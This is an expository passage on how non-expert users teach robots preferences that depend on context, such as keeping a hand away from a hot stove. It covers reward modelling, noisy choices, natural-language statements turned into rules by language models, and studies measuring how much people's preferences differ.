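# How non-expert users teach robots preferences that depend on context

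## What it means for a preference to depend on context

A context-dependent preference is a wish about behaviour that changes with the circumstances. For example, a kitchen robot's arm can pass straight over the stove to reach the counter when the stove is off, but it should keep some distance as the stove warms up and stay well clear when the stove is on high. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses this case to argue that the person's underlying preference, safety ahead of speed, stays the same while the state of the stove changes. Most people who might one day live with such a robot have no training in robotics, so they need a way to teach it this kind of preference without an unreasonable amount of work.

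A trajectory is the path and timing of one robot movement. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that may matter to the user, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the stove, or the time a movement takes. A reward function is a formula that combines the features into one score, and a higher score means a better fit with what the user wants. Its simplest form is a weighted sum:

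R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ (phi) is the value of a feature, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts relative to the others. The robot looks for the trajectory with the highest score. Context means the circumstances that change how the robot should behave, such as the heat of the stove or the sharpness of a carried utensil. Saliency is how much a feature matters in the current context.

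Forsey-Smerek and colleagues treat weight as a property of the person and saliency as a property of the situation. They reason that a cold stove makes distance largely irrelevant for everybody, whether a person generally puts speed or safety first. But people can differ about saliency too. In their study with 12 people, one participant wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove even when it was off.

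### Three ways to model context

The most direct approach gives every context its own reward function, one for the cold stove and another for the hot one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) motivates this with the example of motorway driving, where people drive differently before, alongside and after a merging lane. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.) A program that learns this way must also work out which reward function each example belongs to, possibly without knowing how many functions there are.

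The amount of data needed grows with the number of contexts, because nothing the robot learns about a warm stove carries over to a hot one. For their study with people, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues divided stove heat into eight levels and utensil sharpness into four, which makes 32 combinations that a user would have to teach one by one from scratch. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this repetition the naive solution and proposes to reduce the number of examples needed by using what similar tasks have in common.

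Separate reward functions can be easier to write than a single shared one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people took 51.4% less time on average when they wrote one function per environment than when they wrote one for all the environments. But they wrote the functions by hand rather than answering a robot's questions, and the method then combined the functions on the assumption that they all reflected one common reward.

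A different approach keeps one reward function and feeds the context into it. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) scores a trajectory y in a context x as s(x, y; w) = w · φ(x, y). The features φ depend on the surroundings as well as the movement, so the formula can treat a knife near a person differently from a knife near a wall. Users needed to give only a few rounds of feedback, over a few minutes. Much of the work fell instead to the engineers, who designed features that capture which objects are sharp or fragile.

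The weights themselves can also vary with context. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the context by d numbers and the behaviour by k features. Its method learns a table of d × k numbers that converts any context into a set of weights. With two reference contexts (cold and hot) and two features (stove distance and time), the table has four entries. A half-hot stove gets the average of the cold and hot weights, so the method can produce weights for contexts that were not in its training data. The paper also compares this method with adding the context to the robot's description of the world. The computing time of that alternative grew with the number of contexts, while that of the paper's method did not.

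Averaging two sets of weights cannot reproduce a preference that changes abruptly with context. One simulated user in *Context Matters*, for example, is indifferent to distance from the stove when it is off, but wants a large distance when it is even slightly hot. A neural network in place of the table could represent this preference, but a more flexible model generally needs more examples. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) belongs to the same family, but its program receives no description of the context and must infer a hidden variable for it from expert demonstrations of many tasks.

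Forsey-Smerek and colleagues propose keeping the weights fixed and letting context reshape the features, which they call calibrated features. A calibrated feature takes the ordinary value, such as the distance to the stove, along with everything else the robot knows about the scene, and returns a new value between 0 and 1. Every distance should give the same value when the stove is off, but when it is hot, short distances should give low values and long distances high values. The robot first learns this reshaping from questions about one feature at a time, then learns the weights from questions about overall preference.

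In simulation, reshaping each feature took 100 questions. After five more questions about overall preference, the method ranked 79% to 81% of test pairs correctly when context affected all three features. The best competing method, which had the same 300 preparatory answers but learned the effects of context only implicitly, ranked 71% to 75% correctly. The simulated users were programs that answered from a known reward function, which the researchers built as a weighted sum of calibrated features. The test therefore favoured a method that assumes exactly this structure.

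Varying the weights and reshaping the features are also more alike than their names suggest. Halving a feature's value has the same effect on the score as halving its weight, so the robot cannot tell from a person's choices which one changed. Separating them lets the robot reuse what it has learned. Once it has learned how heat affects the stove-distance feature, it can keep that knowledge when the user decides that speed matters more today or when a new task adds features, and it needs new answers from the user only to update the weights.

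### One choice in two contexts

Suppose the robot can carry a spoon to the counter along two paths. Path A passes close to the stove and takes 5 seconds. Path B stays away from the stove and takes 8 seconds. The reward is the value of the calibrated stove feature minus 0.1 for every second.

| Stove | Path | Stove feature | Cost of time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
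| Cold | B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hot | A | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Hot | B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

When the stove is cold, both paths get the full stove value, so A scores higher because it is faster. When the stove is hot, A loses nearly all of its stove value and B scores higher. The preferred path changes even though each second still lowers the score by 0.1 and the stove feature still has a weight of 1.

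People do not choose with this regularity, and a robot that treated every answer as exact would learn the wrong thing from a single slip. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the two scores into a probability:

P(B chosen over A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the scores. With the hot stove, B scores 0.5 higher than A, so the probability that the user chooses B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. With the cold stove, A scores 0.3 higher, so the probability that the user chooses A is about 57%. Equal scores would give 50%.

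These percentages look low for a choice about a hot stove, but they depend on the scale of the scores. Many versions of the model multiply the gap between scores by a number, usually written β (beta), that represents how consistently the person picks the higher-scoring option. The simulated users in *Context Matters* answer with β = 20. At that setting they would choose B beside the hot stove more than 99.99% of the time, which is probably far more consistent than a real person would be.

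### Context, person or slip

Suppose a household robot asks "A or B?" twice and gets each answer once. The stove may have been cold the first time and hot the second. Two different people may have answered, one of them in a hurry. Or the same person may have answered inconsistently in the same situation. If the robot stored only the answers, it cannot tell these cases apart.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats all of them as one problem, hidden context: information that affects a person's answer but never reaches the model that learns from it. The paper proves that a standard Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the options by their average chance of beating the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. In the two-path example, suppose that the stove is hot for half of the questions and the robot does not record its heat.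 People then choose path B in about 52% of their answers, so the fitted model puts B slightly ahead and the robot takes the long way round every time, even when the stove is cold. More answers of the same kind would only make this ranking more certain.

Effects of context and differences between people have the same mathematics but need different remedies. If the context changes the preference, the robot has to record the circumstances, and the preference should flip back whenever the stove cools. If people differ, it has to record who answered. Suppose one resident weighs each second at 0.3 instead of 0.1. Beside the hot stove, path A then scores −1.4 and path B −1.5, so this resident leans towards A in both contexts, and measuring the stove's temperature would not explain the disagreement with the rest of the household. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*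 (2023) gives a simpler example, in which one person likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the data set pools their answers without names. Such people can be recognised because each of them stays different from one question to the next. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls this "persistent annotator identity" and points out that models lose it when they average over the hidden information separately for each answer. How much people actually differ in their preferences about robots has to be measured.

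To detect inconsistent answers, researchers have to ask the same person the same question again. *FARPLS* (2024), a system for collecting judgements of robot trajectories, includes ten pairs for this purpose and reports the share that a person labels consistently. Some of the clearest figures come from judgements of chatbot replies in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They favoured the same reply again in 73.9% of cases when they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, since the choice becomes closer to random as the gap between the options shrinks. However, ten people is a very small sample, and people may not be equally changeable when judging a robot arm near a stove.

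Some answers that look like mistakes may instead depend on context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which the same person had given different scores to identical chatbot replies. It attributed 57% of them to content that offered no plausible basis for a stable opinion. In another 32%, people could reasonably have judged the reply by more than one standard. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model. A robot's user might likewise think about burns on one occasion and a late dinner on the next, and no sensor would detect the change.

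Noise also means that it takes many answers to detect a real effect of context. At the choice rates above, users pick path A 57% of the time when the stove is cold and 38% when it is hot. A researcher would need roughly 50 to 100 answers in each context to distinguish that difference from chance. The number would fall quickly if users chose more consistently within each context.

### Who the non-experts are

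A non-expert user is a person who teaches a robot without training in robotics or programming, but researchers use the term more loosely. Jain and colleagues define an expert as someone who can demonstrate the best trajectory, and a non-expert as someone who can only improve on what the robot proposes. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) recruited 40 students, 65% of them from engineering and computer science, and classed the 60% who had never programmed a robot as non-experts. The non-experts in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) were 12 people from a campus community, 11 of them men and all aged 18 to 30. Participants in some recent work are closer to the general public. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) plans to recruit people with no background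 in robotics or computer science and have them teach a robot over three visits to a realistic home.

Non-expert users would find it hard to write the reward function themselves. In the two-path example, they would have to know that each second lowers the reward by 0.1 and that passing close to a hot stove lowers the stove feature to 0.1. If they set the penalty for each second at 0.3 instead, the robot would go back to passing the hot stove. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* that users find it hard to set and read the lists of weights that steer the paper's mobile robot.

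Specialists struggle with the task as well. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight weights in the reward formula for a simulated moon lander. They had to match the preferences of a domain expert rather than their own, and could watch the expert's choices between pairs of video clips. The five who worked without extra help adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final formulas touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six saw a running score of how well their formula agreed with the expert's choices, and their landers reached 63%. Both groups were tiny, though well qualified. Trial and error is also normal practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked other teams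 how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight that described their process had adjusted the formula by hand until the car drove acceptably.

A layperson lacks even the means to carry out that trial and error. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 participants teach a program to drive in a racing game. They note that the general public does not necessarily know which examples help a program learn, or when it has learned enough for the teaching to stop. They also doubt that most laypeople could specify a non-trivial task completely in one go. People can usually say in which direction a robot's behavior should change with the context. One participant in the *Context Matters* study wrote, "The hotter the stove is the further away the hand should be." The sentence is clear, but it does not specify a distance or how much the extra seconds matter.

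## Asking people to state the preference in their own words

The simplest way to begin is to ask an open question about how the robot's behaviour should change with the circumstances. Even an imprecise answer can name a feature, a context and the direction of the effect in one sentence. The robot then has to ask about or guess whatever the answer leaves out.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues collected 24 written answers from 12 participants aged 22 to 65. Each participant wrote one answer about carrying utensils near a person and one about moving near a stove. They described their own preferences rather than assigned ones, and wrote each answer before responding to 100 comparison questions on the same subject.

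### What the prompt asked

In the stove prompt, participants read that their task was to teach "how you would like the stove heat to affect" where the hand may go. They were then asked for one or two sentences on how changes in context should affect the hand's distance from the stove. The prompt supplied both the feature and the context, so participants only had to describe how one should affect the other. The researchers' method can handle several contextual factors at once, but they deliberately limited the prompt to one because participants would later inspect what the robot had learned by moving a slider through the levels of a single factor.

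Because of this steering, the answers show only how people describe the effect of heat once someone has mentioned it. We cannot tell whether they would have thought of heat on their own, or brought up a child in the kitchen or a pan of boiling water. Even so, two of the 12 mentioned the carried utensil when answering about the stove, one to say that it did not matter and the other to make an exception for a spatula. Participants also knew that 100 comparisons would follow, so they had little reason to write down every detail.

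### The forms of the answers

More than half of the answers are sliding rules, such as "the sharper, the further". Several answers mix two forms, so each is counted below by its main form.

| Form | Answers | What a robot still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding rule | 13 | Every distance, and the points where the increase starts and stops |
| Threshold | 4 | The exact cut-off, and usually the distance |
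| Zone to stay out of | 3 | The size of the zone |
| List by object | 3 | Behaviour with objects that are not on the list |
| Exception to a sliding rule | 1 | What to do in the exceptional case |
| Statement that context does not matter | 1, also counted as a zone | Which contexts the statement covers |

A sliding rule such as "the hotter, the further" puts the contexts in order but doesn't set how much the distance should change between them. A robot hand that stays 5 centimetres from a warm stove and 12 from a very hot one follows the rule, and so does a hand that stays 5 centimetres from the first and 80 from the second. The rule also has no upper limit, so a robot that applied it literally would carry every knife at the far edge of its reach. Two answers used the word "correlate" without stating whether the distance should increase or decrease, which left the direction to common sense.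 Two others added that a spoon and a spatula are equally sharp. That is useful because the study placed its utensils on four evenly spaced levels of sharpness, and the robot's scale would otherwise separate objects that these people treat alike.

Answers that give a threshold come closest to a usable rule. One participant wanted the robot "at least half the countertop width away" whenever the stove was on at all. To follow this, the robot needs the width of the countertop and a point on the stove to measure from. It also needs a definition of "on" that settles whether a burner that is off but still hot counts. Another participant set the threshold at "hot" but did not say how hot that was.

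A zone that sounds fixed can change with context. One participant described a circle around the stove that the hand should not enter, with no preference about where it went outside the circle. Another also wanted the robot to avoid being close to the stove, but said "close" was probably where the robot would "feel the heat". That zone would grow as the stove heated up and disappear when it cooled, so a robot that stored a single radius would apply the preference incorrectly. The only other zone was a personal space around the human, which no utensil should enter and which should be larger for sharper objects.

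Preferences listed object by object can be more precise, but they cover only the objects named. One participant wanted the knife "very far away", the fork at half an arm's length, and the spatula and spoon a hand's length away. The robot can't tell from this list how far away to keep scissors. A sliding rule, in which distance increases with sharpness, would cover scissors too, if the robot can judge how sharp they are.

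One participant wanted more distance from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand", but did not say how close the hand could then come or why the spatula mattered. If it mattered because people use spatulas over hot pans, the exception should probably cover ladles too.

A robot can ask fewer questions if people say what does not matter. The participant who drew the circle around the stove wrote that the utensil "does not really matter", so the robot need not ask about utensils there. But the participant never mentioned heat, the one factor named in the prompt, so the robot cannot tell whether the circle still applies when the stove is cold.

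Only three of the 24 answers contain a length, each using a hand, an arm or the countertop as the unit. Only three of the 12 stove answers cover what the robot may do when the stove is off or not hot. None covers how much extra time a detour may take, but this was not part of the prompt. The word "distance" is also ambiguous, because the study's stove feature measures only horizontal distance, whereas a person might be happy for the hand to pass high above a hot burner. Two participants wrote about how far away the utensil should be, although the prompt was about the hand.

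### Turning statements into rules and numbers

A language model can fill some of these gaps without asking. In the navigation study by Sethuraman and colleagues, 24 people with a mean age of 29 described in their own words how a mobile robot should behave in pictured indoor scenes, one for practice and four for the study. They were told to cover the length of the route, the distance from people and obstacles, and the speed. The features were therefore given, as in the stove study, but participants could decide which parts of the scene mattered.

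The system processes such a statement in three steps:

1. A model that interprets images describes the scene: the type of room, the lighting, the objects and their rough distances, and whether anyone is present.
2. A language model turns the statement into a written rule that applies under those conditions. It checks the rule against the stored ones and against two requirements that no preference may override, reaching the goal and avoiding collisions.
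3. Another language model reads the scene description and the rules, and sets four numbers between 0 and 1. This preference vector controls how much the robot values a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed.

Participants compared the output of two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2.1, and rated it on seven-point scales. GPT-4o averaged 6.1 for how interpretable the rules were and 5.3 for how understandable the explanations were, while Mistral averaged 6.4 and 5.9. Participants also rated the relevance of the selected rules and the clarity of the explanations in the step that produces the vectors, where the two models did not differ significantly. The robot did not execute the vectors during the study, so the high ratings show that people found the text sensible, but not whether they would have liked the movement.

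The researchers tested the movement separately, with preferences they specified themselves. When they told a real robot to keep as far from people as possible, its average distance from a person in a home kitchen rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres over five runs. Its average speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, although the instruction concerned only distance. Someone who had approved the written rule could not have foreseen the slowdown. In another test, the researchers compared the models' vectors for 27 scenes with vectors they had written by hand. The best model had a mean error of 0.10 and the worst 0.44, but this error measures only agreement with the researchers' reading of the preferences, which the users might not share.

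Two features of the design are risky for preferences that depend on context. First, if a person states no conditions, the language model infers them from the picture. Someone who looks at a dim living room and asks the robot to go slowly may mean dim rooms, living rooms or the whole house, and the picture doesn't show which. Second, the system deletes a stored rule when a new statement contradicts it. But "go straight past the stove" and "keep away from the stove" may belong to one preference, with the first applying when the stove is cold and the second when it is hot. The scene description doesn't record whether the stove is hot, so the two statements could easily look like a change of mind. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting preferences may cause trouble, and conclude that the system should then consult the user instead of leaving the decision to the model.

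### Conditions that people leave out

Most of the evidence on how laypeople phrase conditions comes from phones and smart homes, where they write rules such as "if the temperature drops below 23 °C, turn on the heater". The technology in the older studies is outdated, but the way people express themselves has probably changed less.

In *At Your Command!*, Weigelt, Steurer and Tichy (2020) had 870 people teach an imaginary household robot four skills, such as making coffee, through written descriptions. About 70% of them had no programming experience. The study's instructions asked them to state explicitly that they were teaching a new skill and gave examples, but 37% of the 3,168 usable texts only listed the steps. Although the study did not measure whether people left out conditions, it suggests that a robot cannot rely on an instruction such as "please mention all the circumstances that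 matter".

*InstructableCrowd* (Huang, Azaria and colleagues, 2019), a smaller study, directly measured how many of the required conditions people included in their rules. Twelve people with little or no programming experience created phone rules for six assigned scenarios. When they built the rules themselves in an on-screen editor, they included on average 99% of the required actions but only 85% of the required conditions. The scoring was more lenient for actions, so the real gap may be smaller.

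For half of the scenarios, participants instead described the problem in a chat, and online workers wrote the rule. One participant wanted an alert before the bus came but did not mention the five-minute walk to the stop. The workers chose two minutes themselves. The rule looked complete, but anyone who relied on it would have missed the bus. In other chats, the workers asked for missing details. When one participant wanted a message sent "if I'm going to be late", a worker asked, "what time is late?" The participant answered that it depended on the dinner in the calendar, which revealed a further condition.

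People also rely on the situation to complete what they say. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming*, analysed 205 requests made by voice and gesture in a smart living room. Some people asked for a light to come on "at this time every day", or for a warmer light without saying how warm. Others added a second branch as an afterthought, or withdrew a condition mid-sentence. A system built on a language model converted 91.7% of the requests correctly, but some of its errors involved context. It dropped "at noon" from a request to close the curtains when the user slept on the sofa at noon. It also took "the light next to me" to mean one particular lamp, when the user wanted whichever lamp was nearest at the time. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still have to guess what the user leaves unsaid.

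In another test, ten people created 50 rules for assigned purposes in a virtual living room. The system got 38 right on the first attempt and 48 within three rounds, in which users could rephrase the request or correct the written rule. People were less ambiguous after a misunderstanding. For example, when the system misidentified what they were pointing at, they named the device instead.

Words such as "if" and "when" can also make a condition ambiguous. In *Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023), 11 Italian speakers without programming experience composed rules and explained their choices aloud. They understood the Italian for "as soon as" as a moment and "while" as a lasting state, but "if" and "when" could mean either. One participant said that "when" meant as soon as a person starts talking, but elsewhere said that "when it rains" described something that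 goes on for a time. The study is small, and the paper describes its results as preliminary. The difference matters for a robot because "When the stove is hot, move away" could mean backing away once as the stove heats up, or keeping away for as long as it stays hot.

People also tend to state one side of a rule and leave the other implied. In *Exploring and Complementing End-Users' Requirements in IoT-enabled Systems*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants cooling above 24 °C and says nothing about cold. Their system infers that the user wants the room between 18 and 24 °C and adds a heating rule. The guess is plausible, but the user never mentioned 18 °C. The researchers tested the system on 292 cases built from real smart-home rules, without asking the people who wrote them. In the hardest group of cases, it supplied about 70% of the missing rules, far more than any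 competing method, but about 40% of the rules it generated were irrelevant. An irrelevant heating rule wastes energy, but a wrong guess about how close a robot may carry a knife could injure someone, so it is safer to ask.

### From one sentence to a rule

*Context Matters* has a sentence that would suit conversion: "The hotter the stove is the further away the hand should be." A person or a language model could ask the follow-up questions. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a language model that can send a kitchen robot's user a limited number of messages and then writes up the answers as a numbered list of rules. Its instructions tell it to ask about things such as social context and time of day, but their sample rule, "Always serve drinks cold, never hot", contains no condition. A model that imitated this style could leave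 the context it had just asked about out of its rules.

The stove sentence needs at least ten follow-up questions. The answers here are invented for illustration.

| Follow-up question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which distance counts? | From the hand, or anything it holds, sideways to the nearest hot burner |
| May the hand pass over a cold stove? | Yes |
| Does a burner that is off but still hot count as hot? | Yes |
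| How far away should the hand stay at the lowest heat? | 10 cm |
| How far away at the highest heat? | 50 cm |
| Should the distance grow steadily in between? | Yes |
| Is it better to stay even further away than that? | No |
| If the stove heats up while the hand is above it, should the hand move away at once? | Yes |
| Are there exceptions? | When I ask the robot to stir something |
| How much longer may a movement take to keep this distance? | Three seconds is fine |

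Because a hot burner counts even after someone has switched it off, the robot has to measure the temperature and cannot rely on the position of the dial. Suppose that it distinguishes a cold stove and seven levels of heat, h = 1 to 7. The required distance in centimetres is then:

d(h) = 10 + 40 × (h − 1) / 6

At level 4, this comes to 30 cm. The rule now reads: "While a burner is hot, keep the hand and anything it holds at least d(h) away from it, unless the user has asked you to stir something. If the burner is cold, any distance will do."

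To weigh this rule against time, the robot also has to know how bad it is to come too close. A designer might give the stove feature a value of 1 at the required distance or beyond, and reduce it in proportion below that. At level 4, a path that passes 15 cm from the burner then gets 0.5. If that path takes 5 seconds and a path at the full distance takes 8, the user's last answer implies that the longer path should score higher. With c as the penalty for each second, this means:

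1 − 8c > 0.5 − 5c

so c must be less than about 0.17. But the proportional reduction was the designer's guess. If the user considers 15 cm almost as good as 30 and would give it 0.9, the same answer about three seconds means that c must be less than about 0.03. The user would probably find it hard to state that value in words, and may find it easier to compare the two distances when the robot shows them.

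## Measuring how much people's preferences differ

If nearly everyone wanted the same distance from a hot stove, a manufacturer could build that distance in and the robot would have little left to ask. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues looked for such common ground in the answers that their 12 participants wrote about their own preferences. They sorted the answers about each feature into groups:

| Group | Distance to the person | Distance to the stove |
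|---|---|---|
| Shared a general preference | 6 | 7 |
| Shared a more specific variant | 2 | 0 |
| Alone in their preference | 4 | 5 |

The paper concludes that a common preference may be a useful starting point, but robots still need to adapt to the individual. This is plausible, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than they appear to be.

### How the grouping shaped the counts

A single reviewer grouped the answers by how specific they were. The reviewer put all general answers in one group and gave each detailed answer its own group unless its details exactly matched someone else's. Two people who wrote "the hotter, the further" therefore count as agreeing, even if they had different distances in mind. The groups of six and seven are the people who answered in general terms, and some of them might have disagreed if the researchers had asked for details.

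The same rule separates people whose preferences barely differ. Four people were each in a group of their own for distance to the person. Two of them wrote that the spoon and spatula could go anywhere, and that extra distance stopped mattering beyond a certain point. The only clear difference between these two is that one also wanted the knife further away than the fork, so another reviewer might have grouped them together. The reviewer also placed one fairly detailed answer about the stove in the general group, although it distinguished between being directly above a stove that is on and being near a hot one.

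The steering in the prompts probably also made the answers more alike. The study did collect better data on how much people differ, because all 12 participants judged the same 100 pairs of situations for each feature. Their choices could be used to calculate how often two people disagree about the same pair, but the paper does not report that figure.

### What 12 people can show about everyone else

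Even with a perfect grouping, the sampling error would be large. If 6 of 12 people have the general preference, the 95% interval for its share of the population is about 25% to 75%, using the Wilson method, which is standard for small samples. For 7 of 12, it is about 32% to 81%. These ranges overlap so much that the study cannot show whether people agree more about stoves than about knives. The intervals also assume that the participants were a random sample of future users, which is unlikely for 12 people with an average age of 29.

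A different calculation estimates how many preferences the study missed. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next person brings a new variant is:

P(new) ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of people and n₁ is the number of variants that only one person held. For distance to the person, 4 of the 12 participants described a preference that none of the other 11 did. A thirteenth participant should be about as likely to describe a new one, so the estimate is 4 out of 12, or 33%. For the stove, it is 5 out of 12, or 42%.

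These are rough calculations from the published counts, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not make them. With so few people, either figure could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. How a reviewer groups the answers matters even more. Merging the two similar answers about the spoon and spatula would lower the estimate for distance to the person from 33% to 17%. Putting the detailed stove answer in its own group would raise the estimate for the stove from 42% to 50%. A reviewer who recorded only whether people wanted more or less distance would find one preference per feature, which would make both estimates zero.

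### Four ways in which preferences can differ

The estimate swings this much because "different" can mean several things. Two people can disagree about the direction in which context should change the behaviour, the threshold at which the change begins, its strength, or which parts of the context are relevant at all. Each kind of disagreement shows up only in certain situations:

| Kind of difference | Example | Where it shows |
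|---|---|---|
| Direction | One person wants the robot further from a hot stove, another wants it close by to watch the pan | Near and far positions beside a hot stove |
| Threshold | One wants distance as soon as the stove is on, another only once it is hot | A warm stove |
| Strength | Both want distance from a hot stove, but one wants 20 cm and the other 60 cm | A hot stove, with a short path 20 cm away and a longer one 60 cm away |
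| Relevant context | One cares only about heat, another also about what the robot is holding | The same hot stove, with and without a spatula in the hand |

Ten of the 12 answers about the stove state or imply that the robot should keep farther from a hotter stove, and the other two give no direction. People differ in threshold, strength and relevant context. This suggests that a robot could safely assume the direction for stove heat and ask only about the rest, although a sample of 12 people is too small to rule out exceptions. A study that showed participants only cold and very hot stoves would miss every difference in threshold and overstate how much people agree.

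### Where people keep things

Studies of where household objects belong have used larger samples. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged the same household objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, following their own preferences. The researchers compared every pair of participants using the Jaccard index, which is the number of placements two people share divided by the number of different placements they made between them. For example, two people who each place 10 objects and agree on 5 have made 15 different placements, so they score 5/15, or 0.33. The average score was 0.33 for the kitchen and 0.22 for the living room. A score of 0.22 corresponds to agreement on fewer than 4 objects in 10.

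On average, participants cared more about fitting objects to the room's layout and keeping them within reach than about grouping related items or following convention. People who share one of these principles can evidently still put the same object in different places.

The index may exaggerate the disagreement because it compares exact places. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) reports that when several shelves are identical, people care more about which objects stand together than about which shelf they stand on. If one person keeps all the mugs on the left shelf and another keeps them all on the right, the index shows no agreement about mugs, although both people may have the same preference for keeping the mugs together.

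The same person's arrangements also vary. Ramachandruni and Chernova had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in one environment, such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. For five people who had worked on a fridge, they found that each person's arrangements resembled one another less than arrangements generated from fixed rules did. Some of this variation may come from the objects, which changed from set to set, but a single arrangement is still an unreliable record of what someone prefers.

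Agreement depends heavily on the object. For *Break Out the Silverware* (2025), people looked at a picture of a kitchen and picked the container most likely to hold a given item. The paper measures their agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for bottle openers and 0.27 for Tupperware. The participants were guessing where a stranger keeps things, so these figures measure shared expectations rather than preferences.

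Data cleaning can also hide how much people differ. *Housekeep* (2022) analysed where people thought household objects belonged in a tidy home, but kept only the 8 of every 10 annotations that agreed most. Even then, agreement was mostly fair to moderate, and it was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food. Discarding outliers makes sense for building a robot that satisfies the majority, but it removes the people who matter most when measuring differences in preferences.

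Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 adults where they keep 15 everyday objects and how fixed each place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes and pillows were rated as fixed, and phone chargers as much less fixed. The rating measures how consistent each person is, but the paper treats fixed objects as ones that everybody keeps in the same place. Someone may always hang their keys by the door while a neighbour always leaves them in a bowl in the kitchen. Both would rate the place as fixed, but a robot would still have to learn where each of them keeps the keys.

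The same people then compared two predictions of where objects would be, one based on a resident's personality and the other on the most common location. Excluding ties, they chose the personality-based prediction 28% of the time for objects whose places varied least and 36% of the time for those whose places varied most. They therefore usually preferred the common location, even for the objects that varied most. Either people differ less than the variation suggests, or a short personality test is a poor predictor of where they leave objects such as chargers.

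People's preferences can also fall into a few recognisable groups. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) asked 15 people to sort 26 toys into up to six boxes. Some put all the building blocks together, while others separated ordinary bricks from car-shaped ones. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each person's arrangement from that person's answers about some pairs of toys, using the average answer for the remaining pairs. Even with 300 of the 325 pairs known, they got the whole arrangement right less than 60% of the time. The average works well for pairs on which most people agree, but for the building blocks it matches neither group's preference.

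Abdo and colleagues also surveyed 1,284 people about 179 pairs of groceries and collected 37,597 ratings, or about 210 per pair. People generally gave salt and pepper higher ratings for sharing a shelf than candy and vinegar. A survey of this size could distinguish widely shared preferences from those held by distinct groups and those held by only one person. Nobody appears to have run a survey this large on how stove heat or a sharp knife should change a robot's movements.

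### How close a robot may come

Research on comfortable distance resembles the stove and knife examples more closely, since it measures a preference in centimetres. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes an experiment by Walters and colleagues in which 60% of participants were comfortable at a distance typical of human conversation. The other 40% went much closer, to where another person would seem intimate or threatening. A robot that kept the average distance by default could feel distant to those who went closer and intrusive to the rest.

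Personality accounts for some of the variation. In the same experiment, timid and nervous people wanted more distance. *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020) found an average distance of 48 cm from a small robot, with more agreeable and conscientious participants staying further away. These are correlations across groups, and a robot can't work out from them where to stop for a particular person.

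Preferences can vary more between people than between contexts. In *The black sheep effect*, 18 people stood on average 136 cm from a robot presented as a member of their own group and 150 cm from one presented as an outsider. The standard deviations were 22 and 26 cm, both larger than the 14 cm difference between the averages.

The published averages, standard deviations and test result imply a correlation of only about 0.3 between a person's distances from the two robots, so someone who stood far from one did not reliably stand far from the other. This gives little support to the idea that each person has a stable preferred distance. People may have differed in how they reacted to the outsider, or their distances may simply have varied from one moment to the next. The study measured each person's distance from each robot only once, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

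### Handovers and personal care

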